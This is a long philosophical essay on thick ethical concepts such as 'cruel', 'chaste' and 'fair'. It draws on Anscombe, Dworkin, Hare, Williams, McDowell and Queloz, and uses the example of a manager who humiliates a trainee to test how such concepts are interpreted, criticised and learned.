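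Anscombe proposed that instead of calling an action "morally wrong" we name the kind of wrong, such as "untruthful", "unchaste" or "unjust". It would then often be clear at once whether the term applied. 1000-Word Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"* (2022) illustrates this with a plan to punish one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill many. People can argue for hours about whether that would be morally right, but nobody can seriously deny that it would be unjust.

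Anscombe also explained how plain facts lead to such a description. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, I normally owe him money. The facts do not entail the debt, because special circumstances can always make a difference, and nobody could list them all in advance. I would owe nothing, for example, if we were both acting in a film. If I do owe the money and dodge paying, I am a "bilker", and bilking is a kind of injustice. In the same way, the list, the laughter and the trainee's red face normally amount to humiliating her, but not if the joke was her own idea.

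Anscombe does not straightforwardly support the view that thick concepts fuse evaluation and description. She said that she was using "injustice" in a merely factual way, and that philosophers still had to explain why an unjust man is a bad man. She thought they would first need a better understanding of action, intention and virtue. She also granted that an act's injustice will not affect what I do unless I want to commit or avoid injustice. The Philosophers' Magazine's *GEM Anscombe a snapshot* points out that someone may see perfectly well that a plan involves executing an innocent man and carry on regardless, but a person can also judge a plan morally wrong and carry on.

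A more serious difficulty is that someone may agree that the punishment is unjust and still ask whether to go ahead, given how many people the riot would kill. Changing the vocabulary does not remove this question. Anscombe refused to argue with anyone who thought it open, saying that he "shows a corrupt mind". Many people will sympathize with her when the question is about hanging the innocent. But her list also includes "untruthful", and someone who wonders whether to tell a frightened child a small lie need not have a corrupt mind. "Unchaste" is on the list too, so it matters a great deal who chooses the terms.

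### What makes one interpretation better than another

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, gave the fullest account of moral reasoning as interpretation in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he distinguished criterial concepts from interpretive ones. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a criterial concept, such as *triangle*, comes with a decisive test, and people who disagree about whether a figure is a triangle disagree about whether it passes that test. An interpretive concept, such as *justice*, has no agreed test. People share it because they take part in the same practice of applying it and arguing about it, and they may disagree about almost everything else.

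Dworkin concluded that nobody can work out what "justice" means in neutral terms before asking which institutions are just. In *Justice for Hedgehogs to Debate*, the text of a 2011 lecture in Buenos Aires, Dworkin (2015) said that a theory of what such a concept means "is a substantive moral theory".

In *Law's Empire* (1986) he had illustrated the method with an imaginary community that has rules of courtesy, such as taking off one's hat to the nobility. At first its members just follow the rules. Later they come to think that the point of courtesy is to show respect, and that this point should determine what courtesy requires. Someone may then argue that people are owed respect for what they have done and not for their rank, and that the old rule about the nobility is therefore a mistake about what courtesy requires.

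An interpretation of a practice must fit enough of what people already accept about it, or it will be an interpretation of something else. It must also give the practice a worthwhile purpose, just as an interpreter of a poem relies on some view of what makes the poem, and reading poetry, worthwhile. In ethics, one's interpretation of a value must also support, and draw support from, one's interpretations of other values.

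These tests will not always produce agreement, but Dworkin warned against concluding from disagreement that there is no right answer. Someone who cannot tell which of two interpretations is better should say she is uncertain. Saying that neither is better is a further claim that needs its own argument. Dworkin thought ties would be very rare in law, where there may be a century of statutes and precedents to interpret, but might occur where there is very little material. Cruelty falls somewhere in between. People judge acts cruel or not every day, but nobody has compiled these judgments, and the two colleagues may remember different ones. Ties may therefore be more common in ethics than he expected.

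### Was the reading cruel?

The colleagues can begin with examples they both accept. Kicking a dog for fun is cruel. So is teasing a sensitive person, which is one of Margaret Little's examples. This second example nearly settles the matter, but the manager's defender will deny that this is what happened at the lunch. A doctor who performs a spinal tap is not cruel, and neither are old friends who insult each other all evening.

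Next they can ask why people have the concept of cruelty. Perhaps it is for condemning acts that cause needless pain. This covers the dog and excludes the doctor, but it also covers someone who accidentally shuts a car door on a friend's finger. The manager's defender proposes that the concept is for condemning people who want others to suffer, and says that the manager only wanted a laugh. But children who pull the legs off a beetle to see what it will do don't want it to suffer either, and most people call that cruel. A better suggestion is that the concept picks out people who treat another's suffering as entertainment or as if it did not matter. This fits the dog and the beetle, and it fits the forgotten invitation if the host did not care about the guest. It also explains why people would want the word, since most of us are sometimes at the mercy of people who might treat us that way.

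The result resembles Elstein and Hurka's analysis of cruelty. Elstein and Hurka need a formula that covers every case, so the inconsiderate driver is a counterexample to theirs. But the colleagues only need an account good enough to decide whether the remarks at this lunch were teasing or cruelty, and they can do that without resolving the driver's case.

Teasing and humiliation can use the same words. Old friends can answer back, and either can end the exchange by looking hurt. But when the manager reads out the trainee's mistakes, the trainee has no list to read in return, and reading one would be risky because the manager decides whether she keeps her job. Her new colleagues are also forming their first opinion of her as they listen. In a discussion of Murdoch, Mole observes that the descriptions we use to judge actions morally already commit us to the agent's having a certain state of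 mind or character. Calling the reading "teasing" suggests that the manager was ready to stop if she saw that the trainee was upset, so the colleagues should ask whether the manager was watching the trainee's face.

The accuracy of the list would defend the manager against a charge of lying, but not against a charge of cruelty. Reading a colleague's medical file aloud would be cruel even if the file were accurate. A true list may even humiliate the trainee more than a false one, because the trainee cannot deny it.

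He may add that the manager does this to every newcomer. That answers a charge of favouritism, but a headmaster who canes every new boy is no less cruel to each of them. The manager's consistency may also count against her, because if this was her fifth newcomer, she had four earlier chances to see how people take it. Equal treatment would help her only if it changed the nature of the reading. If everyone at the table, including the manager, had to sit through such a list once a month, the trainee might be taking part in a shared custom rather than just being subjected to it.

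There is therefore a good case for calling the reading cruel if the manager saw the trainee's distress or did not care to look. If she believed that the trainee was enjoying it, "thoughtless" fits better. Whether she would accept the same treatment herself, which was decisive in Hare's 1963 argument, matters much less here because it is evidence of how she would take the reading, and the trainee took it differently.

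But the manager may accept all this and say that a little cruelty is good for newcomers, because it teaches them to be honest about their mistakes. The colleagues have not yet shown that the faults they found in the reading outweigh what she says in its favour.

### When honesty and kindness conflict

Dworkin denied that genuine values ever conflict. He thought that all true values form a network in which each supports the others, an idea he called "full value holism" in a phrase quoted by Carl Knight. Dworkin's example is someone deciding what to tell a colleague about her book. Honesty seems to require a painful answer and kindness a false one. He replied that the two values do not conflict until we have decided what each requires here. A kind lie may be patronizing, and so not really kind. Honesty does not require needlessly harsh candour, which may be demeaning, so the right answer will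 be a kind way of being honest.

Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, sets out the method in four steps.

1. Assume that values do not conflict.
2. When two of them seem to, look for a reinterpretation of one or both that removes the conflict.
3. Check that it is consistent with what we already thought important about the value.
4. If it is, adopt it.

The third step is essential. Without it, Winter points out, one could remove the conflict between security and civil liberties by defining security as safety from all violence except terrorist acts that could be prevented only by violating civil liberties. This definition is consistent, but it does not describe what anyone who wants security wants.

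Winter thinks that the method often works and is a sensible first resort, but that it sometimes fails. He imagines an egalitarian society in which an epidemic breaks out. Enough people have the medical talent to stop it, but the state cannot persuade them to do the work. It must either force them or leave patients without the care that equality guarantees them. Dworkin reinterpreted liberty as the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's moral rights, so taxing people to pay for healthcare does not violate it. Extending this to forced labour would mean saying that the conscripted doctors lose no liberty worth caring about, which is hard to believe.

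Small cases can be just as hard to resolve. Suppose a dying author asks a friend whether her last book, which is bad, is any good. An honest answer would hurt her, and she has no time to write another book. It seems that whatever the friend does will be a little unkind or a little dishonest. One could reconcile kindness and honesty by saying that true kindness never involves a lie, or that honesty does not apply at deathbeds, but either claim would mostly hide what is lost.

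Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, makes a similar but less ambitious use of reinterpretation. She holds that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who lack virtue and cannot tell what such a person would do can follow "virtue rules", such as "Do what is honest" and "Do not do what is cruel". Hursthouse thinks that when two rules seem to conflict, one of them may not apply. In a 1991 article, she suggested that someone who hesitates to reveal a hurtful truth may need to realize that concealing that sort of truth is no kindness. She does not claim that this always works, and she allows that some dilemmas have no resolution.

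So people need some way to decide when reinterpretation fails, and they may seem to need the concept of "ought" to do it. Susan Hurley, in *Natural Reasons* (1989), described how "ought" might play this role without adding a new consideration. A person who deliberates lists her options and the reasons for each, and considers what those reasons amount to. She then looks for other cases, real or imaginary, in which the same reasons conflict but the answer is clear. She tries to find a hypothesis that explains these answers, and applies it to her own case.

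Suppose that ten minutes before her first presentation to a client, a trainee asks her manager whether it is any good. It is dull, and one figure in it is wrong. If the trainee had asked a week earlier, the manager should clearly have told her everything. If a retired colleague wonders aloud whether a talk he gave years ago was dull, the manager may clearly leave the question unanswered. This suggests that a painful truth matters more when the listener can still use it. On that hypothesis, the manager should mention the wrong figure now and wait until tomorrow to say that the presentation was dull.

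Another clear case counts against the hypothesis. A patient with an incurable illness asks what is wrong with him, and most people think the doctor must tell him, although he cannot use the answer to get well. Perhaps people also have a claim to the truth about their own lives, whether or not it helps them. If the manager revises her hypothesis to include this claim, she may still wait until tomorrow to mention that the presentation is dull, but she should not tell the trainee that it is excellent.

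Hurley thinks that to say the manager *ought* to do this is to say that the best account of how honesty and kindness bear on each other favours it. "Ought" reports the outcome of the deliberation and is not a further reason for either side. This answer is attractive, and it explains why "Because you ought to" is a poor reply to someone who asks why she should be honest. But the clear cases in the example are judgments about what the manager *should* or *may* do, and those judgments are thin. Thick concepts supply the reasons, but a person who had only thick concepts would have no clear cases of this kind to work from.

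### Which concepts come first?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four positions on whether thick or thin concepts are prior.

- Thin first: *good*, *bad* and *ought* are prior, and thick concepts depend on them for their meaning or explanation. Hare, Blackburn, and Elstein and Hurka accept this.
- Thick first, or thick centralism: the dependence runs the other way. Sophie Grace Chappell and Julia Annas have defended this.
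- No priority: each kind depends on the other. Hurley and Jonathan Dancy take this view.
- No general relation: thick and thin concepts as such do not depend on each other in any interesting way. This is Väyrynen's position.

Hursthouse's rules fit badly with the view that thin concepts come first. She claims that even toddlers can know what it takes to follow a rule such as "Be kind to your brother". If thin concepts came first, the practical force of "Do not do what is disloyal" would presumably come from the badness or wrongness of disloyalty, and the rule would only be an abbreviation. A defender of thin concepts can accept that consequence, because a toddler can also follow "Don't touch the stove" without knowing anything about burns, even though burns are what give the rule its force.

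Bernard Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether they should. He thought that they could know many things in these terms, and that thin concepts such as *good* come with reflection. If he is right, people can have thick concepts without thin ones, so the first and third views are both false. But such people may not be possible. A member who called an act both brave and disloyal would have to decide how to act. If she concluded that loyalty mattered more on that occasion, it would be hard to deny that she had some idea of what to do all things considered, even if she had no word for it.

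The same example counts against putting thin concepts first. People probably could not understand *bad* without counting some things as bad, such as cruelty or dishonesty, just as they probably could not understand *coloured* without knowing any colours. Those who put thin concepts first can reply that a descriptive concept such as *painful* would do as an example. Still, mutual dependence seems the most plausible of the four as an account of deliberation, where people need both specific reasons and a way to reach a verdict when these conflict. It leaves open whether *cruel* can be analysed as a description plus *bad*, since two concepts may depend on each other in use even if one is simpler.

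### Circles and simultaneous equations

Interpreting the concept of cruelty looks circular, because the interpreter uses her idea of cruelty to pick out settled examples, uses the examples to work out the point of the concept, and then uses that point to decide what is cruel.

Dworkin compared the interpretation of moral concepts to solving simultaneous equations. If *x* + *y* = 10, then *x* and *y* depend on each other, and we cannot find either. If we also know that *x* − *y* = 2, then *x* must be 6 and *y* must be 4. The values still depend on each other, but we don't consider the solution circular. In the same way, a view about cruelty and a view about respect can support each other, as long as there are enough independent constraints.

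The comparison also shows how interpretation can fail. If the second equation is 2*x* + 2*y* = 20, it adds nothing to the first, and infinitely many pairs of numbers fit. If it is *x* + *y* = 12, no pair fits. A set of moral beliefs may likewise allow several coherent interpretations or none. Dworkin was confident that the constraints are rich enough and do not contradict each other, but the comparison gives no reason to believe either. Settled examples may also be consistent with each other because a community shares a prejudice.

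In Buenos Aires, the philosopher Martín Farrell raised a related objection to Dworkin's view. Dworkin called a moral claim true when the best arguments supported it, and Farrell said a sceptic could accept this because the sceptic meant something else by "true". Dworkin answered that truth is also an interpretive concept, to be understood along with sincerity, accuracy and responsibility, and that each domain needs its own account of truth. This reply brings more concepts into the argument, but the argument is still circular. That may be the best anyone can do, because a person who rejects every moral belief at once has no basis for assessing any of them. But it will not persuade a sceptic who wanted support from outside ethics.

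Independence matters in the argument about the lunch too. The colleague who condemned the reading relied on examples involving dogs, beetles and headmasters, not on her verdict about the reading itself, and her opponent could have produced an example that forced her to concede.

Arguing from examples in this way requires consistency. If she calls the reading cruel because the manager treated the trainee's distress as entertainment, she must say the same when a manager she likes does it, or point to a relevant difference. This requirement is called universalizability, and interpreters need it. Even Kovesi's requirement that people form concepts from a point of view anybody can take somewhat resembles Hare's impartiality.

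This brings back only part of Hare's theory. The colleague does not have to show that she could prescribe her judgment from the position of everyone involved, and she does not have to add up preferences. Like Anscombe's grocer, she cannot list every relevant difference in advance, but she can recognize an exception when she meets it and explain why it matters.

Hare might answer that her question about what the concept of cruelty is for belongs to his critical level of thinking, and in a way it does. But at that level, the pleasure ten colleagues take in the trainee's embarrassment would count in favour of a narrower concept. For Dworkin, it would count only if somebody could explain why that pleasure is worth protecting.

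## Can a community's thick concepts be criticized or rejected?

Suppose the manager's office has its own thick concepts. A newcomer who laughs along when the manager reads out her mistakes is a *good sport*, and one who cries is *thin-skinned*. The staff rarely disagree about who is which. If they interpret these concepts by their purpose and by settled examples, they may well conclude that the trainee is thin-skinned and needs more practice at being laughed at.

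A follower of Hare will say that this happens when people reason only with the concepts they inherit. They inherit the prejudices too, and careful interpretation only helps them apply those prejudices more consistently. A formal test does not depend on the office's vocabulary. The manager has to say whether she can prescribe the reading for a case in which she is the trainee, and anyone can ask her that without using the words "thin-skinned" or "good sport".

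We can use such a test to criticize how communities apply the word "chaste." Many communities have called an unmarried woman unchaste for sleeping with a man, and ruined her prospects, while thinking no worse of the man. Universalizability requires them to judge him the same way or to name a universal feature as their reason for judging him differently. If they name his sex, Hare can adapt his story about the bacillus and ask what they would say if an infection turned men into women.

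But a community that condemns both sexes equally passes this test, and its members may sincerely accept the same condemnation for themselves if they stray. Likewise, someone who thinks a carnival lewd may want the police to stop her too if she joins in. To criticize these people, Hare has to add up preferences, including those of people who want chaste neighbours. The formal test is good at detecting double standards but much less good at detecting a bad concept that people apply evenly. Still, the formalist fairly asks how people who judge by their thick concepts could ever find fault with those concepts.

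### Calling women cute

Simon Blackburn raised this question in *Ruling Passions* (1998) using the word "cute". Many people call babies and puppies cute but object when a man says it of an adult woman. On Blackburn's account, the man notices something about her and responds with admiration and arousal. A critic can agree that she has the features he notices but deny that they are a reason to respond that way. This criticism requires separating what he notices from how he responds. If "cute" stood for a single, indivisible evaluative perception, he could answer that he just sees that the woman is cute and that his critics fail to see it. Blackburn therefore thought that John McDowell's view, which treats moral judgment as something like perception, encourages a self-serving complacency.

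Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, largely share Blackburn's non-cognitivism but reject this argument. They discuss another of his examples, a boarding-school bully who teases a shy newcomer. If the bully already thinks it wrong to tease shy people but has let other attitudes override that judgment, a talking-to may be enough on either theory. If he does not think it wrong, Blackburn must try to change the bully's general goals and McDowell must try to change what the bully is sensitive to, and both would need something like education. McDowell's view also gives the bully no excuse to ignore his critics, because it holds that what people see depends on their training and that they can learn to see more, much as a listener can learn to hear jazz as more than noise.

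This reply shows that the bully has no better excuse on McDowell's theory than on Blackburn's, but it leaves open what a critic should tell him. In the case of "cute", at least, critics can tell the man that he is treating a grown woman like a puppy, that this is patronizing, and that he would not talk that way about a male judge. These objections don't require a neutral description that fits everything he calls cute and nothing else, so critics can make them without first settling the dispute about separability.

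### A society that never asks

Bernard Williams thought that people could know things using concepts that others reject, and that they could lose this knowledge by thinking about it. He imagined a hypertraditional society, as uniform and unreflective as a society could be. His argument, with *chaste* as the example, goes roughly as follows.

1. "Chaste" is world-guided, so the facts about Isolde can make "Isolde is chaste" true, and the members can believe it for the right sort of reason. That makes it knowledge.
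2. They have never asked whether living by this concept is a good thing. Thin judgments come only with reflection, on Williams's view, so "Isolde is chaste", as the members use it, does not imply any.
3. One member starts to ask whether this is the right way to go on, perhaps after meeting foreigners who live differently. She needs thin concepts to ask this, because she is standing back from the thick ones.
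4. She may decide that the old way is fine. But she may also decide that it is not, and gradually stop thinking of people as chaste or unchaste.
5. She then no longer makes the judgments that expressed her knowledge, so she no longer has it. She has not found out that the judgments were false, and she can even see that they were knowledge when she made them.

Williams concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge". Queloz (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* that Williams meant this to hold only if ethical judgments belong to a way of life that a society has come to inhabit. If the villagers were instead trying to discover the same ethical truths as everyone else, their mistake about chastity would be an ordinary one.

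Williams thought that thin concepts had little content and that philosophers relied on them too much, but his villager cannot question her society without them. A formalist could readily accept this and add that ethics begins with her questions.

### Is anything really lost?

One objection is that the villager can stop admiring chastity and keep the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two ways to do this. She might give the word a new evaluative point, for example by using "chaste" as a criticism, or shelve it as no longer suited to how she sees the world. Either way, she could still tell that Isolde is chaste. Blomberg's *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (2007) quotes a 1997 passage in which Hare makes a similar point. A "hard-bitten person" who does not esteem kindness can still recognize kind people and predict whom others will call kind. Blomberg thinks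 this misses McDowell's point, which concerned an outsider who has never tried to understand why people esteem kindness. But the hard-bitten person is a good model for a former insider.

Queloz answers on Williams's behalf by distinguishing two ways of using a concept. An engaged user of "rude" treats the rudeness of a remark as a reason not to make it, and rude people irritate her. A disengaged user can apply the word just as accurately but does not regard the reasons that go with it as reasons for him. On this reading, the villager can still use "chaste" after reflection, but only as a disengaged user. She can see that the others know that Isolde is chaste, but she no longer shares that knowledge.

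This makes Williams's claim easier to believe and also less startling. The villager can still say whether Isolde is chaste, how she found out, and what the neighbours will think of it. She has lost the habit of caring, and it is not obvious why she should lose any knowledge as a result. A former Catholic may likewise remember which sins are mortal. A defender of Williams would say that she knows which acts the Church *counts* as mortal sins but no longer judges that any act *is* one. But if she stopped because she no longer believes in God, she presumably thinks the old judgments were false, and if they were false, they were never knowledge.

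A. W. Moore, in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, draws another objection from Williams's own book on Descartes, where Williams argued that knowledge is of what is there regardless of who is looking. If two people know things that seem to conflict, there must be some account of how both things belong to one world. Giving that account requires reflecting on what each person knows. So knowledge must be able to survive the reflection that shows it to be knowledge.

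Moore replies that we can recognize people's knowledge without sharing it. A historian may learn enough about a village to see that its members were right, in their circumstances, to call Isolde chaste. In explaining this she *mentions* their concept without *using* it. Moore compares this to how judgments depend on time. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can no longer truly make that judgment ourselves, because we are at a different point in time. One could object that we still know nobody had walked on the moon before 1969. But the people of 1960 were not thinking about 1969, and philosophers disagree about whether any sentence we could say now expresses exactly what they knew.

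Moore sees another weakness in the comparison. Nobody can go back to 1960, but it is less clear what stops the villager from going back to her old concept. He suggests that she would lack the confidence. Suppose people sort one another with a word that they believe tracks a genetic difference, and then discover that there is no such difference. Even if they sorted accurately by their own standard, it is hard to see how they could use the word sincerely again while remembering why they dropped it. Moore admits that he is more sceptical about this part of Williams's doctrine, and he has reason to be. Some adults convert to a religion whose history they know well, and begin to sincerely call things sinful. Williams would have to say that they have stopped reflecting, which many of them would deny.

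Whether reflection destroys knowledge here depends largely on whether praise is part of the meaning of "chaste". If it is, a villager who comes to see nothing good in sexual restraint must conclude that nobody ever knew that Isolde was chaste. If it is not, she can stop praising restraint and still know that Isolde was chaste. Reflection destroys knowledge only when nobody can use a concept without sharing a certain outlook, yet judgments made with the concept stay true after somebody rejects that outlook. Some concepts may meet both conditions, but "chaste" is not a clear example.

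### Criticism from within

The hypertraditional society makes criticism look harder than it is, because its members have to invent the general question of whether to go on as before. People in real communities have many thick concepts, which can support conflicting judgments about the same practice. A colleague who dislikes the phrase "good sport" can say that the readings are cruel. In a village that shames unchaste women, someone can call the shaming cruel too, or accuse the men who join in of hypocrisy. The villagers use these words themselves, so they cannot easily dismiss the criticism as foreign.

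Sometimes the word a critic needs does not exist yet. Queloz lists *genocide*, *gaslighting* and *mansplaining* among recent additions to our thick concepts. Before there was a word for gaslighting, a woman whose husband kept making her doubt her memory could describe what he did, but she may have struggled to show that it was a recognizable kind of wrong.

Critics can also dispute what a concept is for. In a game, a good sport is someone who loses gracefully in a contest she agreed to enter. The trainee never entered a contest, so a colleague can argue that the phrase does not apply to her, whether she laughs or cries. Similarly, someone might argue that people rightly admired chastity for the faithfulness it involved, and that an unmarried couple can be faithful too. But this may no longer be an account of chastity. If a revision throws out most of the settled examples of a concept, it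 is more honest to call it a recommendation of a different virtue.

The remaining course is to give up the concept. Oscar Wilde, when his opponents at his trial asked about a story they considered blasphemous, refused to use the word. Queloz points out that Wilde could instead have agreed that the story was blasphemous, if one insisted on looking at it that way, and added that nobody should think about art in those terms. This would have been a stronger rejection in one respect, since no one could have accused him of not understanding the charge. (It would probably have been a worse defence in court.)

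Queloz also describes a young man who often uses a derogatory slang word and later finds it objectionable. The word may have picked out an easily observable feature, so some of his statements using it may have been true. When he gives the word up, he loses a way of knowing things, but Queloz regards this as an ethical gain. Williams makes a similar point about a businessman who says, in a discussion of rivals, that he and his colleagues could of course have them killed but should set that option aside. In Williams's view, a better man would not have thought of killing them. Dropping a word does not always free someone from the concept, though. A woman who has rejected the whole idea of chastity may still feel guilty about sex.

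Whichever of these courses critics take, they rely on some concepts that they are not questioning at the time. A community's concepts could all be bad, so a formalist may find this reliance unsatisfying. But Hare's test has the same problem, because what people put into it also depends on their upbringing. The best safeguard is probably to have several sources of criticism, including formal ones such as the question "Why only the women?", which requires no special concept.

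### Reasons to keep a concept

Critics who stop using *chaste* but keep *cruel* should be able to explain why. They need what Queloz calls "reasons for reasons". The cruelty of an act is a reason not to do it, and we can also ask what reason we have to let considerations of cruelty guide us.

Most people never question most of their concepts, and in Queloz's view they do not have to. The question becomes pressing when a concept has alternatives, the person is aware of them, and she sees no independent reason to prefer her own. Learning that people at Charlemagne's court had no concept of online privacy does not weaken anyone's confidence in it, because it is obvious why we need the concept and they did not. Learning that the concept of a human right became widespread in something like its present form only in the 1970s is more unsettling, because it is less obvious what to make of that.

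A concept's history can unsettle us in two ways, and Queloz thinks the second matters more. First, we may find that we have the concept only because of a series of accidents, and could easily have had another. This need not worry us if we also have good reasons to prefer our concept, since we were simply lucky. Second, we may find that we have no good reason to prefer it to the alternatives, which is worse even if we were always bound to end up with it.

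The reasons also have to be independent of the concept they support. Queloz gives the example of defending liberalism by appealing to people's need for autonomy. This defense is coherent, but the need for autonomy is itself a liberal idea. The manager would make the same mistake if she defended "good sport" by saying that it shows who fits in, when fitting in at her office means laughing at the readings.

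Williams thought we could never know that our thick concepts were the right ones. On his view, a concept survives reflection if nothing we discover leads us "to give it up, lose hold on it, or simply drift away from it", and after that we need confidence. Queloz thinks Williams set the standard too high by asking for concepts that are best absolutely. It would be enough to know that a concept is best for certain people in certain circumstances, which people can find out. They may have to give up the concept if those circumstances change.

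This is a sensible way to approach *chaste*. Imagine a society in which land passes from father to son and nobody can establish who a child's father is. Its landowners would understandably want a concept that discourages wives from sleeping with other men. That need disappears once there are paternity tests, or once people care less about inheritance through the male line. But the wives bear most of the burden, and they might have been better off without the concept all along. Whether the society has reason to keep it depends on whose needs count. Something like Hare's impartiality seems hard to avoid here, because it is difficult to defend a concept to the people who suffer under it while counting only the needs of those who benefit.

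### Is fairness an English idea?

If thick concepts answer to needs, how much they vary should depend on how much people's needs and circumstances vary. Differences between communities are easy to overestimate. Queloz retells a story from Herodotus about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, what he would have to pay them to burn theirs, as the Greeks did, and they begged him not to speak of such horrors. Herodotus took this to show that custom rules everything. But both peoples also seem to have thought that sons owe their dead fathers respect, though they disagreed about what that respect required.

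Other concepts are harder to match. The ancient Greeks spoke of *thumos*, which a person could think and feel in and with, and could even speak to. A scholar can learn to tell true statements about *thumos* from false ones without thinking of herself in that way.

In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that the everyday word "fair" expresses an idea peculiar to modern English-speaking culture, and that other languages have no exact equivalent. German, for example, borrowed the word from English. Wierzbicka paraphrases words using a few dozen simple meanings, including *good* and *bad*, that she believes every language can express. If she is right that every language can express those two, no actual society lacks thin concepts, and the hypertraditional society is purely imaginary.

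People can have the idea of fairness even if their language has no exact equivalent of the English word "fair". Dutch children complain that something is not *eerlijk*, which also means "honest", and German children can say that it is *ungerecht*, or unjust. Neither word matches "fair" exactly, but an English parent would recognize the complaint.

Behavioural evidence counts against the view that caring about unequal shares is peculiar to English speakers. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) let children accept or refuse unequal shares of sweets, knowing that a refusal would leave both them and their partner with none. In all seven societies, children from some age on refused to accept less than their partner. Older children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also refused to accept more, but those in the other four societies did not.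 A child who refuses the smaller share may simply be envious, so refusing the larger one is better evidence of a concern for fairness, and only some societies showed it. This suggests that people nearly everywhere object to some unequal treatment, at least of themselves, but that the concepts they build on this objection differ in scope.

### Disagreement and objectivity

People who use "chaste" and people who refuse to may agree about everything Isolde has done, so more evidence about her won't settle their dispute. They disagree about whether to judge her in these terms at all. Many moral disagreements are probably partly like this. The colleagues who argued about whether the reading was cruel shared a concept and could test their views against examples. If one of them says instead that the trainee was a bad sport, and the other says nobody should care whether someone is a bad sport, they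 have to argue about what that concept is good for.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The staff agree about who is thin-skinned because they learned the word together. According to *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, Williams contrasted ethics with science in general. He thought that people might come to accept a scientific claim *because* it is true, but that to explain on reflection why they came to accept an ethical claim, we would have to discuss their history and society, even if the claim is true. A moral realist will ask why both explanations could not be right, for example in the case of slavery. But she should at least admit that the staff's agreement about the trainee proves very little.

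Williams accepted a "relativism of distance", on which there is sometimes no need to call another society's outlook right or wrong. He rejected as absurd the view that every society is right by its own lights, which would also give the manager an easy way out. Queloz argues that the distance that matters is practical. Whether we approve of King Arthur's court affects no decision we have to make, and we may learn more by asking why its concepts made sense to the people there. But if the family next door is threatening a daughter for being unchaste, the neighbours have to decide whether to help her, and they will need their own concepts to decide.

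On this view, some concepts are more local than others. Almost any community has a use for a concept like *cruel*, and an outsider can see why. *Chaste* depends much more on particular arrangements for sex, marriage and property. To justify the concept *thin-skinned* to the trainee, the manager would have to give a reason that did not already assume that newcomers ought to put up with being laughed at.

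## How do people acquire thick concepts, and do they judge by them?

People learn *cruel*, *honest* and *fair* from others, as the manager's staff learned *thin-skinned*, but they learn them mostly in early childhood. Philosophers who disagree about what these concepts contain also tend to disagree about what children learn.

On one account, children acquire a thick concept in two steps. A girl hears her parents say "mean" when she pulls her brother's hair, hides his bear or laughs at his drawing, and she works out which acts the word covers. She also sees them frown, and learns to disapprove of whatever the word covers. The steps may overlap, but either could happen without the other. A child who had taken only the first could identify mean acts as reliably as anyone without disapproving of them.

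On the other picture, nobody can take the first step alone. The girl sees little in common between pulling hair and laughing at a drawing until she realizes that her brother minds, and that this matters. She then also starts to notice things nobody has pointed out, such as that he has gone quiet. John McDowell calls the result of such an upbringing a "second nature", a phrase from the Aristotelian tradition. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argues that upbringing gives people habits of thought and action that open their eyes to reasons. In his view, these reasons are there whether or not anyone has learned to see them.

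This would explain why the visitor who recorded what the staff call cruel kept failing to follow their use of the word. But growing up in an office like the manager's would also give people a second nature, one that leads them to see a newcomer's tears as weakness. McDowell expects people to correct their upbringing one part at a time while relying on the rest, so he can't guarantee that they will correct a bad one.

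### "Be kind to your brother"

Julia Annas, a defender of virtue ethics, compares learning a virtue to learning a practical skill. According to Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, Annas thinks the learner must partly understand what she is learning and must want to learn it, which Annas calls a "drive to aspire". Parents begin with rules that use the names of virtues, such as "Be honest". Later the young person may see that a friend in hospital is being brave. Presumably nobody gave her a rule about hospitals, so she has grasped something about bravery that was not in her first examples.

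In *Virtuous People and Moral Reasons*, Annas gives an account close to McDowell's, although hers starts with instructions a child could follow without understanding much. Adults tell children what to do and which kinds of action to avoid, and in time people come to notice that others need help or encouragement.

Rosalind Hursthouse's claim that toddlers know what it takes to follow "Be kind to your brother" is plausible, but it does not settle which picture is right, because a toddler may take the rule to mean only "Don't hit him, and give him a turn". To find out whether she understands more than this, we would have to watch her in a new situation. Suppose her brother trips in front of his friends and wants everyone to pretend that nothing happened. The short list does not cover this case, and a child who has learned that kindness means hugs would make it worse by hugging him, as most toddlers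 probably would.

Even so, a child can learn something from "Be kind" that she can't learn from "Give him a turn." When her brother pushes her away, she can discover that she hasn't yet been kind, whereas she has nothing more to discover about following the rule on turns once he has had his.

Adams observes that Annas imagines parents and children who are quite deliberate about particular virtues. Much early teaching is less orderly. A parent who says "Stop it, that hurts him" tells the child what to notice and that it is a reason to stop, without naming a virtue. So children might learn much of what *mean* involves before they can use the word.

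### What young children object to

Some evidence suggests that people do judge by thick concepts. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of psychological research, describes an experiment in which pairs of three-year-olds agreed to play a game together. The experimenters had trained one child in each pair to play properly. The other child then spoiled the game in one of three ways: by deliberately doing something else, by not knowing how to play, or because the apparatus broke. The trained children protested more, with remarks like "that's wrong", and were more upset when their partner spoiled the game on purpose.

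Three-year-olds can already treat deliberate acts differently from acts done in ignorance or by accident, which anyone must do to use the word "mean" properly. They also get angry about the deliberate acts, as McDowell would expect, although the two-step picture allows this too if both steps come early. The word "wrong" is thin, but in a game it may only mean that somebody is playing incorrectly.

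Another experiment in the same review supports the two-step picture slightly better. Three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game the way another child preferred, although they preferred a different way. Only the five-year-olds were more likely to play that way than children who had made no agreement. It seems that three-year-olds can recognize and resent a broken commitment before their own commitments have much influence on them. But the experiments used different children and different games, and many adults also notice other people's broken promises more quickly than their own.

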